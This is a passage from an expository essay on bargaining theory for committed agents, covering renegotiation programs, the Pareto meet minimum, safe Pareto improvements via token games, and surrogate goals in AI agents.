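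Suppose the players exchange lists of acceptable solutions and apply one that appears on both. If player 1 lists all three and player 2 lists only the egalitarian solution, they use the egalitarian solution. Player 1 would have done better by listing only Kalai–Smorodinsky, if player 2 had found out in time to adjust its own list. If each player lists only its favourite without seeing the other's list, they have no solution in common. A longer list makes agreement more likely but also makes it easier for the other player to get its favourite.

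Player 1 could try to exclude evidence about player 2's demands from the procedure and use only evidence about things like outside offers. This would make player 1 harder to exploit, but it would still demand 66.7 even if it knew that player 2 would never accept less than 42.9. The two kinds of evidence are also hard to separate, because past behaviour often fits several explanations.

A player can also change the facts before anyone models them. For example, player 1 could pay for an outside offer it never intends to take, just to improve its share. Binding threats work the same way, because an accurate model has to include them in the disagreement point. The players would need to agree on which commitments the model should leave out, perhaps by using the disagreement point from before either made any threats. Player 1 would object if it had the better threats.

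### What the agent hasn't thought of

An agent may also commit before it has thought of a relevant possibility, which is different from being unsure about one it has thought of. For example, its list of solutions can't include one it has never heard of. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 essay, asks what an updateless agent should do when it discovers such a possibility after committing.

Its example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first, knowing how Alice will respond to each move, and she sees his move before making her own. A normal predictor dares if he foresees that she will then swerve, and swerves if he foresees that she will dare regardless. Alice should therefore adopt a policy of always daring. But there may also be "crazy" predictors, who dare whatever Alice will do.

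With the earlier payoffs for Chicken, always daring gives Alice 3 against a normal predictor and 0 against a crazy one. Swerving when the predictor dares gives her 1 against either type. If she knows about both types from the beginning, she should swerve when the chance of a crazy one is above two thirds.

Suppose Alice first thinks of crazy predictors when she sees the predictor dare. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery, sticks to its plan and crashes if the predictor is crazy. An *open-minded* one asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best with that prior. It remains updateless in that it doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence about which type it is facing.

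However, a normal predictor can exploit this. If he foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and then swerve, he dares, and she gets 1 instead of 3. The essay considers a version of open-mindedness that rejects any policy change that would make it exploitable in this way. That version always dares in this example, so it averages only 0.6 if 80% of predictors are crazy, whereas the exploitable version gets 1. In general, no agent can always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that was best by its revised prior. The essay argues for the exploitable version on the grounds that an agent with full awareness from the beginning would have made the same choice.

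In the discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo objected that agents can influence what others become aware of. An agent could commit to some outlandish strategy because it expects the others to notice, revise their priors and give in, which would restart the commitment race. The reply was that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors all along, since normal predictors would have taken advantage of her then too. Kokotajlo didn't see why this made the exploitation less objectionable. He thought it plausible that an agent's revised prior is harder to influence than its ordinary beliefs, because the agent revises the prior only when it encounters something it had never considered, but he wanted to know how much of the problem this would solve.

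The same thing can happen with bargaining solutions. Suppose player 1 commits to the procedure with Kalai–Smorodinsky, having never considered the egalitarian solution, and then meets a player 2 that has committed to equal gains. If player 1 is closed-minded, the talks fail. If it is open-minded, it asks how many such players it should have expected. By the earlier 72% threshold, it should accept equal gains if it would have expected more than 28% of its partners to insist on them whatever it did.

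Whether player 1 accepts equal gains depends on how it sets a prior for a possibility it has just discovered. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular proposal, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged but doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get. Player 1 could treat both types of partner as equally likely and accept equal gains. Or it could estimate how agents come to insist on equal gains, conclude that only 10% of them do, and refuse. Player 2 prefers the first method.

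## What to do when demands turn out incompatible

Two players may prepare carefully and still find that one has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the other to equal gains. Both then get nothing unless their commitments include a fallback. A good fallback preserves part of the gain without encouraging either player to demand more in the first place. These aims conflict, because players have less reason to avoid a clash when they would lose less from it.

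### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

Yudkowsky's policy of accepting an unfair demand just rarely enough that it doesn't pay, or graded refusal, already contains a fallback. If player 2 considers equal gains fair, it has to keep its acceptance rate just below these limits:

| Player 1 demands | Limit on player 2's acceptance rate | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
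| 42.9 (egalitarian) | 100% | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 60 (Nash) | 71% | 42.9 | 28.6 |
| 66.7 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 64% | 42.9 | 21.4 |
| 90 | 48% | 42.9 | 4.8 |

When player 1 demands 66.7, player 2 expects about 21.4, which is half of what it considers fair but more than the zero it would get by always refusing.

At exactly these limits, player 1 would expect the same payoff from every demand, although player 2 much prefers the smaller ones. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which presents the policy as a children's lesson, therefore makes the probability of acceptance fall a little faster as demands become more unfair, so that a more unfair demand leaves the demander worse off. For example, player 2 could accept a demand for 60 with a probability of 70% and a demand for 66.7 with a probability of 62%. Player 1 would then expect 42 from the smaller demand and 41.3 from the larger. In the lesson, this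 isn't retaliation, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

Arbital's encyclopedia article *Ultimatum Game* defends refusing a demand, even though refusing may look irrational once the demand has been made. The proposer may have worked out the responder's policy before choosing what to offer, so a policy of refusing can lead to better offers. Others defend updateless agents in much the same way.

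A commenter on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* suggested two reasons why the proposer, player 1, might adjust to such a policy. Player 1 may be able to read player 2's code and see that a high demand will fail, or it may expect most agents to accept only roughly fair divisions. The author repeated that player 1 may instead expect player 2 to adjust, and added that insisting on fairness against everyone is risky because some agents may have committed to high demands.

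The risk of graded refusal depends on how many player 1s adjust to it. Suppose some ask for 42.9 when they see that player 2 uses graded refusal, and the rest demand 66.7 whatever player 2 does. Graded refusal then gives player 2 an average of 42.9 against those who adjust and 21.4 against the rest. If player 2 would get 33.3 from everyone by always giving in, graded refusal is better when more than 56% of player 1s adjust. Outright refusal is better than giving in only when more than 78% do, so grading the refusals makes insisting on fairness considerably safer. A player 2 known to accept anything is unlikely to keep getting 33.3. If the player 1s who adjust would ask such a player for 99, graded refusal is better once about 22% of player 1s adjust.

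Graded refusal is less attractive when both players are sincere. If each yields to the other's demand at the highest rate its limit allows, they yield as often as in the equilibrium where both randomise. Their average payoffs are then 42.9 and 33.3, and they still clash 8% of the time.

### Lists of worse and worse offers

Two players with different ideas of fairness can avoid relying on chance by agreeing to an outcome that both consider worse than fair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduced this idea with four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation throughout gives each player 12, and mutual defection throughout gives each 8. Suppose I consider (12, 12) fair and you consider (11, 13) fair, with my payoff listed first. If I accepted (11, 13), I would reward you for a self-serving idea of fairness.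 But I can safely accept (10, 11), because you get less than the 12 you would have had by sharing my view. You can safely accept it too, because I get less than the 11 you were willing to give me.

To find such a compromise, each player prepares a list of offers, starting with the agreement it considers fair. Each later offer is worse for both sides. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a player starts at (100, 100) and moves to (98, 99), then (96, 98), giving up 2 of its own payoff for every 1 the other loses. The players settle where their lists meet. If the lists become too lopsided before then, the players fall back on the no-deal outcome.

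In the running example, player 2's list starts at (42.9, 42.9) and player 1's at (66.7, 33.3). The meeting point depends on how much of its own payoff each player gives up for every unit it takes from the other:

| Own payoff given up per unit taken from the other | Lists meet at |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28.6, 14.3 |
| 5 | 39.9, 28.0 |
| 10 | 41.7, 30.8 |

Neither player gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness. At a rate of 5 to 1, player 1 gets 39.9 if its list starts at the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement, 41.5 if it starts at the Nash agreement and 42.9 if it starts at equal gains. Yudkowsky warns against tailoring the list to the other player's claims, because this would give others a reason to exaggerate their claims.

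Steep lists waste less. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong took this to its limit by removing the penalty, so that each player gets what the other considers fair for it. Player 1 gets 42.9, its share under equal gains, and player 2 gets 33.3, its share under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Both players do better than at any of the meeting points in the table.

But player 1 also gets 42.9 under Armstrong's rule if it claims that (100, 0) is fair, and player 2 then gets nothing. One commenter worried about "pirates", agents who choose whatever hurts the other side most when their own payoff is the same either way. Even a small penalty would deter them. The same commenter thought that agents who could read each other's code perfectly would reduce the penalties towards zero and end up with Armstrong's rule.

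Yudkowsky had a different objection, that a few exploitable agents in a population can spoil Armstrong's rule for everyone. Suppose 5% of player 2s will accept the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement, and a player 1 who claims equal gains gets 42.9 with every player 2. Under Armstrong's rule, claiming Kalai–Smorodinsky gives player 1 an average of 44.0, so every player 1 has a reason to claim it, and the other 95% of player 2s each lose 9.5 as a result. A large enough penalty prevents this. With lists that descend at 5 to 1, the same claim averages only 41.2, so player 1 does better to claim equal gains.

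The penalty has to account for the other side's alternatives. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer who is offered only half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price can get the rest next door on the same terms. Graded refusal has the same weakness. If player 1 can take its demand for 66.7 to a new player 2 after each refusal without losing anything, it will eventually find one that accepts.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalised the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The fair set describes what a player will tolerate after demands turn out incompatible, but the player also has to decide whether to take part in such a procedure.

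*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that some agents would refuse to use descending lists. In its example, an AI called Clippy is confident that another AI, Friendly, will back down if a clash would be damaging. If Clippy agreed to use the lists, Friendly would have less to fear from a clash and might demand more, so Clippy refuses.

This effect can be large. In the running example, if the lists meet at (39.9, 28.0), player 2 still gets 28 from a clash. It should therefore insist on 42.9 if it thinks player 1 is more than 36% likely to yield, whereas without lists the threshold is 78%. Suppose player 2 puts the chance at 60%, and player 1 knows this. Without lists, player 1 can insist on 66.7 and get it, because player 2 will yield. With lists, player 2 will insist on 42.9, so player 1 gets only 39.9 if it insists too.

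A defender of the lists can reply that player 2 should promise to demand the same amount whether or not player 1 takes part. According to the essay, this might work, but player 2 probably couldn't easily make the promise credible. Player 1 would have to verify what player 2 would have demanded if player 2 had held different beliefs, perhaps after many other things had influenced its decision over a long period.

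### Programs that renegotiate

Two programs that can read each other's code can check this more easily. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct a *renegotiation program* from two parts. One is a default program, which bargains as the player would have bargained anyway. The other is a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome another outcome that is at least as good for both players. The program works as follows:

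1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If the functions give the same result, it carries out its part of that result. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

Suppose two programs' default demands are 66.7 and 42.9, and both renegotiation functions replace these incompatible demands with (42.9, 33.3). Each program checks that the defaults are incompatible and that the functions agree, then demands only its part of the replacement. Similarly, in the Scheduling Game, two assistants that would otherwise insist on different slots could agree to meet in Slot 3.

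The paper proves that players have no reason to avoid these programs, provided they are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. Not punishing it means that when two programs don't renegotiate, each responds to the other as it would have responded to the other's default. Suppose player 1 adds a renegotiation function to its default. If player 2's program doesn't renegotiate, or has a function that gives a different result, nothing changes. If the functions agree, neither player is worse off than before. So adding the function never hurts player 1, whatever player 2 submits. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who expects to do equally well either way will choose to renegotiate, since this creates more chances to coordinate.

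However, the functions have to agree exactly. If player 1's function replaces a clash with (60, 40) and player 2's replaces it with (50, 41.7), both still get nothing. The players have many improvements to choose from and prefer different ones, as they did with the original agreements.

### Accepting a set of outcomes

The paper's next version therefore lets each program specify a set of acceptable improvements. If the sets overlap, a rule called the selection function picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

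Suppose player 1 accepts any improvement that gives player 2 at most 33.3, and player 2 accepts any improvement that gives player 1 at most 42.9. The best outcome in the overlap is then (42.9, 33.3), the same as under Armstrong's rule. If player 2 instead lets player 1 have up to 66.7, the overlap also includes player 1's favourite agreement, (66.7, 33.3), and the programs settle on that. Player 1 can thus protect itself against a stubborn partner and still do better if player 2 is flexible.

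But a player can lose by accepting more outcomes. Suppose player 1 accepts only outcomes that give it at least 50 and give player 2 at most 33.3, and is considering adding (42.9, 33.3). This would help against a player 2 that never lets player 1 have more than 42.9. If player 2 instead accepts only (42.9, 33.3) and (55, 30), player 1 gets 55 without the addition, because (55, 30) is the only outcome both players accept. If player 1 adds (42.9, 33.3), the selection function may choose that outcome instead, giving player 1 12.1 less than it would have received.

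Player 1 can avoid this loss by making its set conditional, so that it includes (42.9, 33.3) against the stubborn player 2 but not against the other one. In the paper's algorithm, each program's set may depend on the other program's whole rule for choosing its set, but not on the set that results, so neither program has to wait for the other's output.

The players still need the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing one is a pure coordination problem, in which the players need to match but don't care which option they match on. Suppose player 2 has to accept a selection function that always picks the outcome player 1 likes best. Player 2 can compensate by removing from its set any outcome it doesn't want picked. In general, the players can reproduce the result of any selection function under any other by shrinking their sets to that one result. They might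 therefore choose a selection function as they would a programming language, rather than by which player it favours.

This argument moves the conflict into the choice of sets. It also assumes that each player expects the other to adjust its sets fully. If player 1 thinks player 2 won't trim its set, player 1 has a reason to prefer the selection function that favours player 1.

### A guaranteed minimum

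Player 1 has to decide which outcomes to add to its set. DiGiovanni and colleagues find some that it can add without risk under certain assumptions, and show that if both players do this, neither gets less than a certain minimum.

The *Pareto meet minimum* is the payoff pair that gives each player the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. The concept comes from Matthew Rabin's work on players who talk before a game. If only the three solutions are available in the running example, player 1 gets least under the egalitarian solution and player 2 gets least under Kalai–Smorodinsky, so the Pareto meet minimum is (42.9, 33.3).

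Suppose the players would otherwise clash and get nothing. Under the paper's method, each player adds its own *Pareto meet projection* of that outcome. Player 1's projection contains the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 33.3 and player 1 anything from 42.9 to 66.7. Player 2's contains the outcomes that give player 1 exactly 42.9 and player 2 anything from 33.3 to 42.9. The only outcome in both projections is (42.9, 33.3).

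More generally, a player's projection starts from the outcome the programs would otherwise reach. If the other player's payoff is below that player's minimum, the projection raises it to the minimum. Otherwise, the other player's payoff stays the same. The player using the projection gets at least its own minimum and at least its original payoff.

The theorem applies to any pair of programs that are each optimal given their player's beliefs but leave at least one player below its minimum. If both players add their projections, the new programs are still optimal given the same beliefs, and each player gets at least its minimum. The players don't need to have correct beliefs or agree on a bargaining solution.

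Besides the earlier assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation itself, the theorem requires each player to be certain that if it adds its projection, the other player will either leave its own set unchanged or add outcomes from that same projection. The selection function must also be *transitive*, meaning that if the overlap gains outcomes at least as good for both players as the current choice, the new choice must be at least as good for both as the current one.

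The proof compares player 1's old program with its new one against each program player 1 thinks player 2 might use. If player 2's program accepts none of the added outcomes, the result doesn't change. If it accepts some and the programs had failed to agree before, they now get one of the added outcomes, which is at least as good for both players. If they had already agreed, transitivity ensures that the new choice is no worse for either player. Player 1 therefore never loses by adding its projection, and neither does player 2.

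Once both players have added their projections, neither can end up below its minimum. If one did, both sets would contain the point where the two projections cross, which gives each player at least its minimum. The programs would then have chosen that point or something at least as good.

Adding outcomes beyond player 1's projection, such as (60, 40), can backfire on player 1, even though they are better for both players than the minimum. If a player 2 that would have accepted (66.7, 33.3) sees that player 1 will also accept (60, 40), it has a reason to remove (66.7, 33.3) from its set and make sure of 40. The outcomes in player 1's projection don't create this incentive because they never give player 2 more than 33.3.

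*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) compares the result with proposals by Yudkowsky and Armstrong. Those proposals describe a procedure that gives everyone their minimum if everyone uses it, but they don't prove that each player would choose to use it. The theorem shows that players lose nothing by adding their projections. To conclude that players will add them, the paper also assumes that they prefer larger sets when they expect to do equally well either way.

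### Can the offer backfire?

The assumption that the other side won't respond by bargaining harder looks less secure now than when the paper appeared. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) says the algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally to anyone who uses a program of the same type.

Suppose player 1's set includes (60, 40), and player 2 is deciding whether to accept that or hold out for (42.9, 42.9). Without a fallback, player 2 gives up a certain 40 for a chance of 42.9, so it should hold out only if it is more than 93% sure of success. If player 1 also offers (42.9, 33.3) as a fallback, player 2 risks losing only 6.7, so it needs to be only about 70% sure. Offering the fallback may therefore cause player 2 to drop (60, 40) from its own set, which the theorem assumes will not happen.

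Under the proposed repair, player 1 offers the fallback only if player 2 bargains no harder than it would have without the offer. If player 2 responds by dropping (60, 40), it loses the fallback as well, so it gains nothing from the offer by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni expects the repair to be straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

Even with the repair, a player may deliberately ignore the details of the other's program for fear of being exploited, and set its demand according to something cruder, such as whether the other player renegotiates at all. A player that doesn't renegotiate might then demand more from everyone who does, which would be the kind of punishment that the theorem rules out.

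The repair also makes verification harder, because player 1 has to know how player 2 would have responded to a program that player 1 didn't submit. In a program game, player 1 can learn this by reading player 2's code. It would be much harder to learn if player 2 were a government, or an AI system that decided after long deliberation.

Macé and colleagues list further conditions. The players must choose their programs independently, know all the payoffs and find each other's commitments perfectly credible. Each must also either think that its own choice is negligible evidence about the other's or ignore such evidence. They expect that the result can be extended to players with private information by using commitments to reveal that information under certain conditions. DiGiovanni's agenda adds that unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't need independent choices, but that this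 still needs checking. The independence condition matters because a player that commits early may hope to influence what the other side commits to.

### What the minimum is worth

If every deal in the running example is available, the theorem guarantees neither player more than the 0 it gets if the talks fail. The efficient agreements range from (0, 50) to (100, 0), so each player gets 0 in its worst one.

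The guarantee matters more when failure is worse than giving in completely. Suppose a clash leads to a fight that leaves each player with −30. The efficient agreements haven't changed, so the minimum is still (0, 0), and each player now gains at least 30 from renegotiating. In Chicken, the minimum is (1, 1), because a player who swerves while the other dares gets 1. Renegotiation would therefore replace a crash with an outcome at least as good for each player as being the only one to swerve. Macé and colleagues apply the same reasoning to mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the theorem rules out annihilation.

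The players can also raise the minimum by ruling out some agreements in advance:

| Efficient agreements still available | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|
| Whole frontier | 0, 0 |
| All three solutions | 42.9, 33.3 |
| Nash and egalitarian | 42.9, 40 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash | 60, 33.3 |
| Nash only | 60, 40 |

The players benefit from narrowing the range of solutions even if they never agree on one. If they agree only that the answer must be one of the three, they guarantee themselves 42.9 and 33.3, where previously they had no guarantee. This should be easier than choosing a single solution, since both gain from ruling out the extremes. They may still argue about how far to narrow the range. Player 1 would like to exclude the egalitarian solution, which would raise its minimum to 60, and player 2 would like to exclude Kalai–Smorodinsky, which would raise its minimum to 40.

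To raise the minimum, the players have to make the other agreements unavailable, for example by using a marketplace that enforces only the three solutions. Privately considering the other agreements unfair isn't enough, because the theorem covers every efficient outcome that the game allows.

More rounds of renegotiation won't necessarily get the players much above the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that their bound is tight in bargaining problems, meaning there are always beliefs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions but leave the players arbitrarily close to the minimum, even after many rounds in which both gain each time.

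Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to hold out until the last round and then most likely accept (66.2, 33.8). Player 1 has to offer some improvement each round but sees no reason to let player 2 end up with more than 33.8, so it makes tiny concessions that raise player 2's payoff by 0.5 in total. Player 2 has similar beliefs about player 1 and also concedes only 0.5. They finish at about (43.4, 33.8), although each expected to end up very near its favourite agreement. Guaranteeing them more than the minimum would require stronger assumptions about what they believe. Rabin had earlier found that players who merely talk before a game are guaranteed even the minimum if they know each other's strategies, but not if they can be wrong about them.

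A high minimum also affects what the players demand, as the essay's Clippy feared. If a clash is sure to end at (42.9, 33.3), player 1 gets at least as much by insisting on 66.7 as by settling for 42.9. Player 2 likewise loses nothing by insisting on 42.9. Both may therefore always insist and end up at the minimum. Without renegotiation, one of them might have yielded for fear of getting nothing, and they would have reached an efficient agreement.

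DiGiovanni considers two conditions that player 1 might set before agreeing to renegotiate with player 2. *Participation independence* requires player 2 to make the same demand it would have made if player 1 had not taken part. This holds automatically in a program game, because each player chooses its default without seeing the other's choice. *Foreknowledge independence* requires player 2 to make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that player 1 would not take part. For example, if player 2 demands 42.9 whatever player 1 does, but would have demanded 33.3 had it expected player 1 not to renegotiate, then it satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

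Which condition players should insist on remains an open question. DiGiovanni finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, but the condition has an advantage when some agents don't renegotiate. Player 2 might raise its demand from 33.3 to 42.9 because it expects renegotiation to prevent a clash. If player 1 insists on 66.7 and doesn't renegotiate, player 2 gets nothing instead of 33.3.

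## Improving the outcome without settling which solution is right

Renegotiation repairs a clash after the players have bargained, and a player who expects the repair may bargain harder. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, change the game before anyone bargains. They replace it with one that has the same strategic structure and better payoffs, without predicting or choosing which equilibrium the players will reach. This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off however the original game would have gone.

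Most agreements aren't safe in this sense. In ordinary Chicken, an agreement that both players will swerve gives each of them 2, so a player that expects to get 3 by daring while the other swerves will refuse it.

### The same dispute without the war

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that oil is discovered in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can demand the desert or leave it to the other, with or without raising an army. Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Both therefore raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

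Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission it trusts to bargain better than it could. The parliaments can jointly give their commissions new instructions to raise no army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. A parliament could enforce this by basing its commission's pay on the outcome and paying the same for such a clash as for a war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs to themselves, but the countries don't fight if both demand the desert.

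To show that neither country can lose, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare three versions of the game: the original with four options per country, the version with only the two armed options, and the unarmed replacement. They need two assumptions:

1. Players never choose a strictly dominated option, meaning one that pays less than some other option whatever the other player does. Removing such an option doesn't change how they play.
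2. Players play isomorphic games alike. Two games are isomorphic if their options match up one to one, and each player's payoffs in one game are its payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The number and the constant may differ between players.

Each assumption gives an *outcome correspondence*, a claim about which outcome the players would reach in one game if they would reach a given outcome in another. The first assumption is that the commissions act in the original game as they would if they had only the armed options. The second is that they make the matching choices in the unarmed game. So if they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands instead, and every other outcome is worth the same as before. Neither parliament has to know how likely the war was. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a replacement is a safe Pareto improvement exactly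 when some correspondence makes every outcome at least as good for every player.

### Chicken with Concede

The parliaments' plan works only if each can verify what the other's commission is trying to achieve, which is hard when people decide in their own heads. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, use a *token game* instead. The players first commit to what they will actually do after each possible combination of written choices. They then write their choices on paper and reveal them together. The written choices have no other effect. Anyone can check afterwards whether the players kept their word, so a court could enforce the arrangement.

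The following example comes from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Player 2 has an extra option, conceding:

| Chicken with Concede | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 never concedes, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. Yet conceding gives a total payoff of 8, and no other outcome gives more than 6. The players could agree to concede and share the 8, but if each expects to win the original game and get 5, no division of 8 satisfies both.

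The token game offers them dares and swerves only, and turns each original payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

| Choices on paper | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players have committed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that both really dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays 3 |
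| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays 4 |

In the original game, a player should dare if it thinks the probability that the other will dare is below 1/6. The threshold is also 1/6 in the token game, so the players have no new reason to dare or to swerve. If they choose as they would have in the original game, neither can end up worse off. For example, if player 1 would have won, it still gets 5, and player 2 gets 3 instead of 1.

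The players commit to crashing 5/12 of the time because replacing the crash with something pleasant would give both more reason to dare. The new game therefore has to keep the crash as bad as before in proportion to the other outcomes.

Some games need no payments. In an example from the 2025 paper, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each may expect close to 5 from sending its navy while the other only announces a claim, but no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. Their token game turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2. The outcome worth (5, 0) becomes (5, 2), which the countries produce with a 2/3 chance of (8, −1) and a 1/3 chance of (−1, 8). They would never reach either of these outcomes by default, because each requires a country to claim the whole passage, which is a strictly dominated option.

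### When an improvement exists

The payoffs of a Pareto-efficient outcome can't change, because any change would leave one of the players worse off. This also restricts the other outcomes, because a player's new payoffs must lie on a straight line when plotted against its old ones. If two different payoffs stay the same, all of that player's payoffs do. The same is true if one payoff in the middle of the player's range stays the same, because tilting the line around that point would lower some payoffs on one side.

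In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld first let the players burn some of their own payoffs, which can improve the outcome. In one of their games, the players get (5, 0) instead of (4, 0) by reaching (5, 5) and having player 2 burn its 5. If player 2 kept any of it, its incentives in the rest of the game would change.

In a two-player game, burning provably allows an isomorphic improvement in exactly two cases. Both depend on which of the outcomes left after removing dominated options are efficient, compared with everything the players could jointly reach in the full game. In the first case, none of the remaining outcomes is efficient. In the second, they include exactly one efficient payoff pair, that pair gives at least one player its highest remaining payoff, and that player gets a different payoff in some other remaining outcome.

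The demand game with three demands fails this test. It has no strictly dominated demands, and its three matching pairs, (66.7, 33.3), (60, 40) and (42.9, 42.9), are all efficient. Each player's payoffs from these pairs therefore have to stay the same, which fixes both players' lines, so a clash must still give both players 0. The players also can't agree on one outcome that is at least as good for both as every outcome of the game, because it would have to give them at least 66.7 and 42.9, which isn't feasible.

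The same difficulty arises whenever two players disagree about which of several efficient agreements to make, because two efficient payoff pairs among the remaining outcomes are enough to rule out an improvement. Chicken with Concede is an exception because lotteries that include conceding are better for both players than (5, 1) or (3, 3). Even in that game, only player 2 could gain without payments. The outcome (1, 5) is still efficient, and player 1's payoff of 1 lies in the middle of its range.

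When the players can pay each other, the relevant quantity is their total payoff. An improvement exists if no remaining outcome has the highest total in the full game. If some do, one player must get the same payoff in all of them. That payoff must be the player's highest or lowest among the remaining outcomes, and the player must get a different payoff in at least one other remaining outcome. Chicken with Concede meets these conditions because only conceding gives a total of 8. The demand game again fails, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash agreements both total 100 and neither player gets the same payoff in both.

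### Selling the cost of a clash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a third method that nearly always works. For example, if the option to concede is removed from Chicken with Concede, the players' payoffs total 6 in every outcome except a crash, where they total −18. The players commit that if both nominally choose to dare, both will actually swerve and then each pay 12 to whoever holds a certain security. This leaves each with 3 − 12 = −9, the same as in a crash. Before they play, they sell the security to an outsider and split the price.

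If the outsider thinks each player will dare with probability 1/6, a payment of 24 has a 1/36 chance of being made and is worth 2/3. The players' expected total under those beliefs rises from 5⅓ to 6, the highest possible. The arrangement is like insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum now and pay out if things go badly. The outsider is making an ordinary bet and needs to estimate how the players will behave, but the players don't need to make that estimate.

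Selling the security must not change how the players act. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the buyer has no other contact with the players, that the players make no other commitments before the sale, and that the players don't see the price until they have played. Otherwise, the players could raise the price by committing to clash more often, or use the price to infer what the buyer expects. If no outsider is willing to bet, two groups playing separate games can swap their securities.

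An improvement of this kind exists for a buyer who considers every remaining outcome possible, unless all those outcomes have the same total and no removed outcome has a higher total. One therefore exists in the demand game. Suppose each player can demand its share under either the Kalai–Smorodinsky or the egalitarian solution, and both randomise as in the equilibrium where they clash 8% of the time. They average 42.9 and 33.3. The security pays the buyer the difference between 100 and the total the players would have had, which is worth 23.8 on average. If they sell it for that amount and split the money equally, their averages rise to 54.8 and 45.2. After a clash, they make a deal worth 100 in total and give all of it to the buyer.

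But this assumes that players can transfer payoffs freely, which would change the running example. They could then divide 100 however they liked, and all three solutions would recommend 50 each. Player 1 could still insist on 66.7, but could no longer use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to justify it.

### Random games

To see how often each method works, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1.

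| What the players can commit to | Games with an improvement | Games where only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% |
| One agreed outcome with payments | 10.1% | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |
| New goals for representatives | 6.4% | 0% |
| New goals with payments | 12.1% | 0% |

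Payments make token games far more useful, though in 71% of the games they improve, only one player can gain. That player will want to propose the improvement, but the other is indifferent to it and may ask for something in return. The figures also depend on what counts as an irrational option. If the players also never choose an option that a lottery over other options would beat, token games with payments improve 51.6% of the games.

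Games with random payoffs provide little evidence of how often real bargainers could use the method. A random game may have no dispute over efficient agreements, while the demand game consists almost entirely of such disputes.

The methods also differ in how hard it is to find improvements. For token games with burning or payments, a standard optimisation method finds the best improvement quickly, even in large games. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether giving representatives new goals would help is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) prove the same for players who can only promise not to use certain options. Deducing improvements from an arbitrary list of assumptions about how games correspond can also be intractable, but the two assumptions used here don't cause that problem when the players compare a limited number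 of games.

### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one player can make the change alone, by using a *surrogate goal*. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a 2017 essay by Baumann and tests it in language models. Suppose Bob's AI agent runs his business, and Alice wants him out of the local market. She threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves. Bob can make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

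This works only if Alice believes that the agent cares equally about both threats. She then has no reason to prefer either one, and may still choose the advertisements. Bob could make his agent a little less willing to give in to threats of advertisements. But if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal, he would have changed how his agent responds to an ordinary threat, possibly for the worse.

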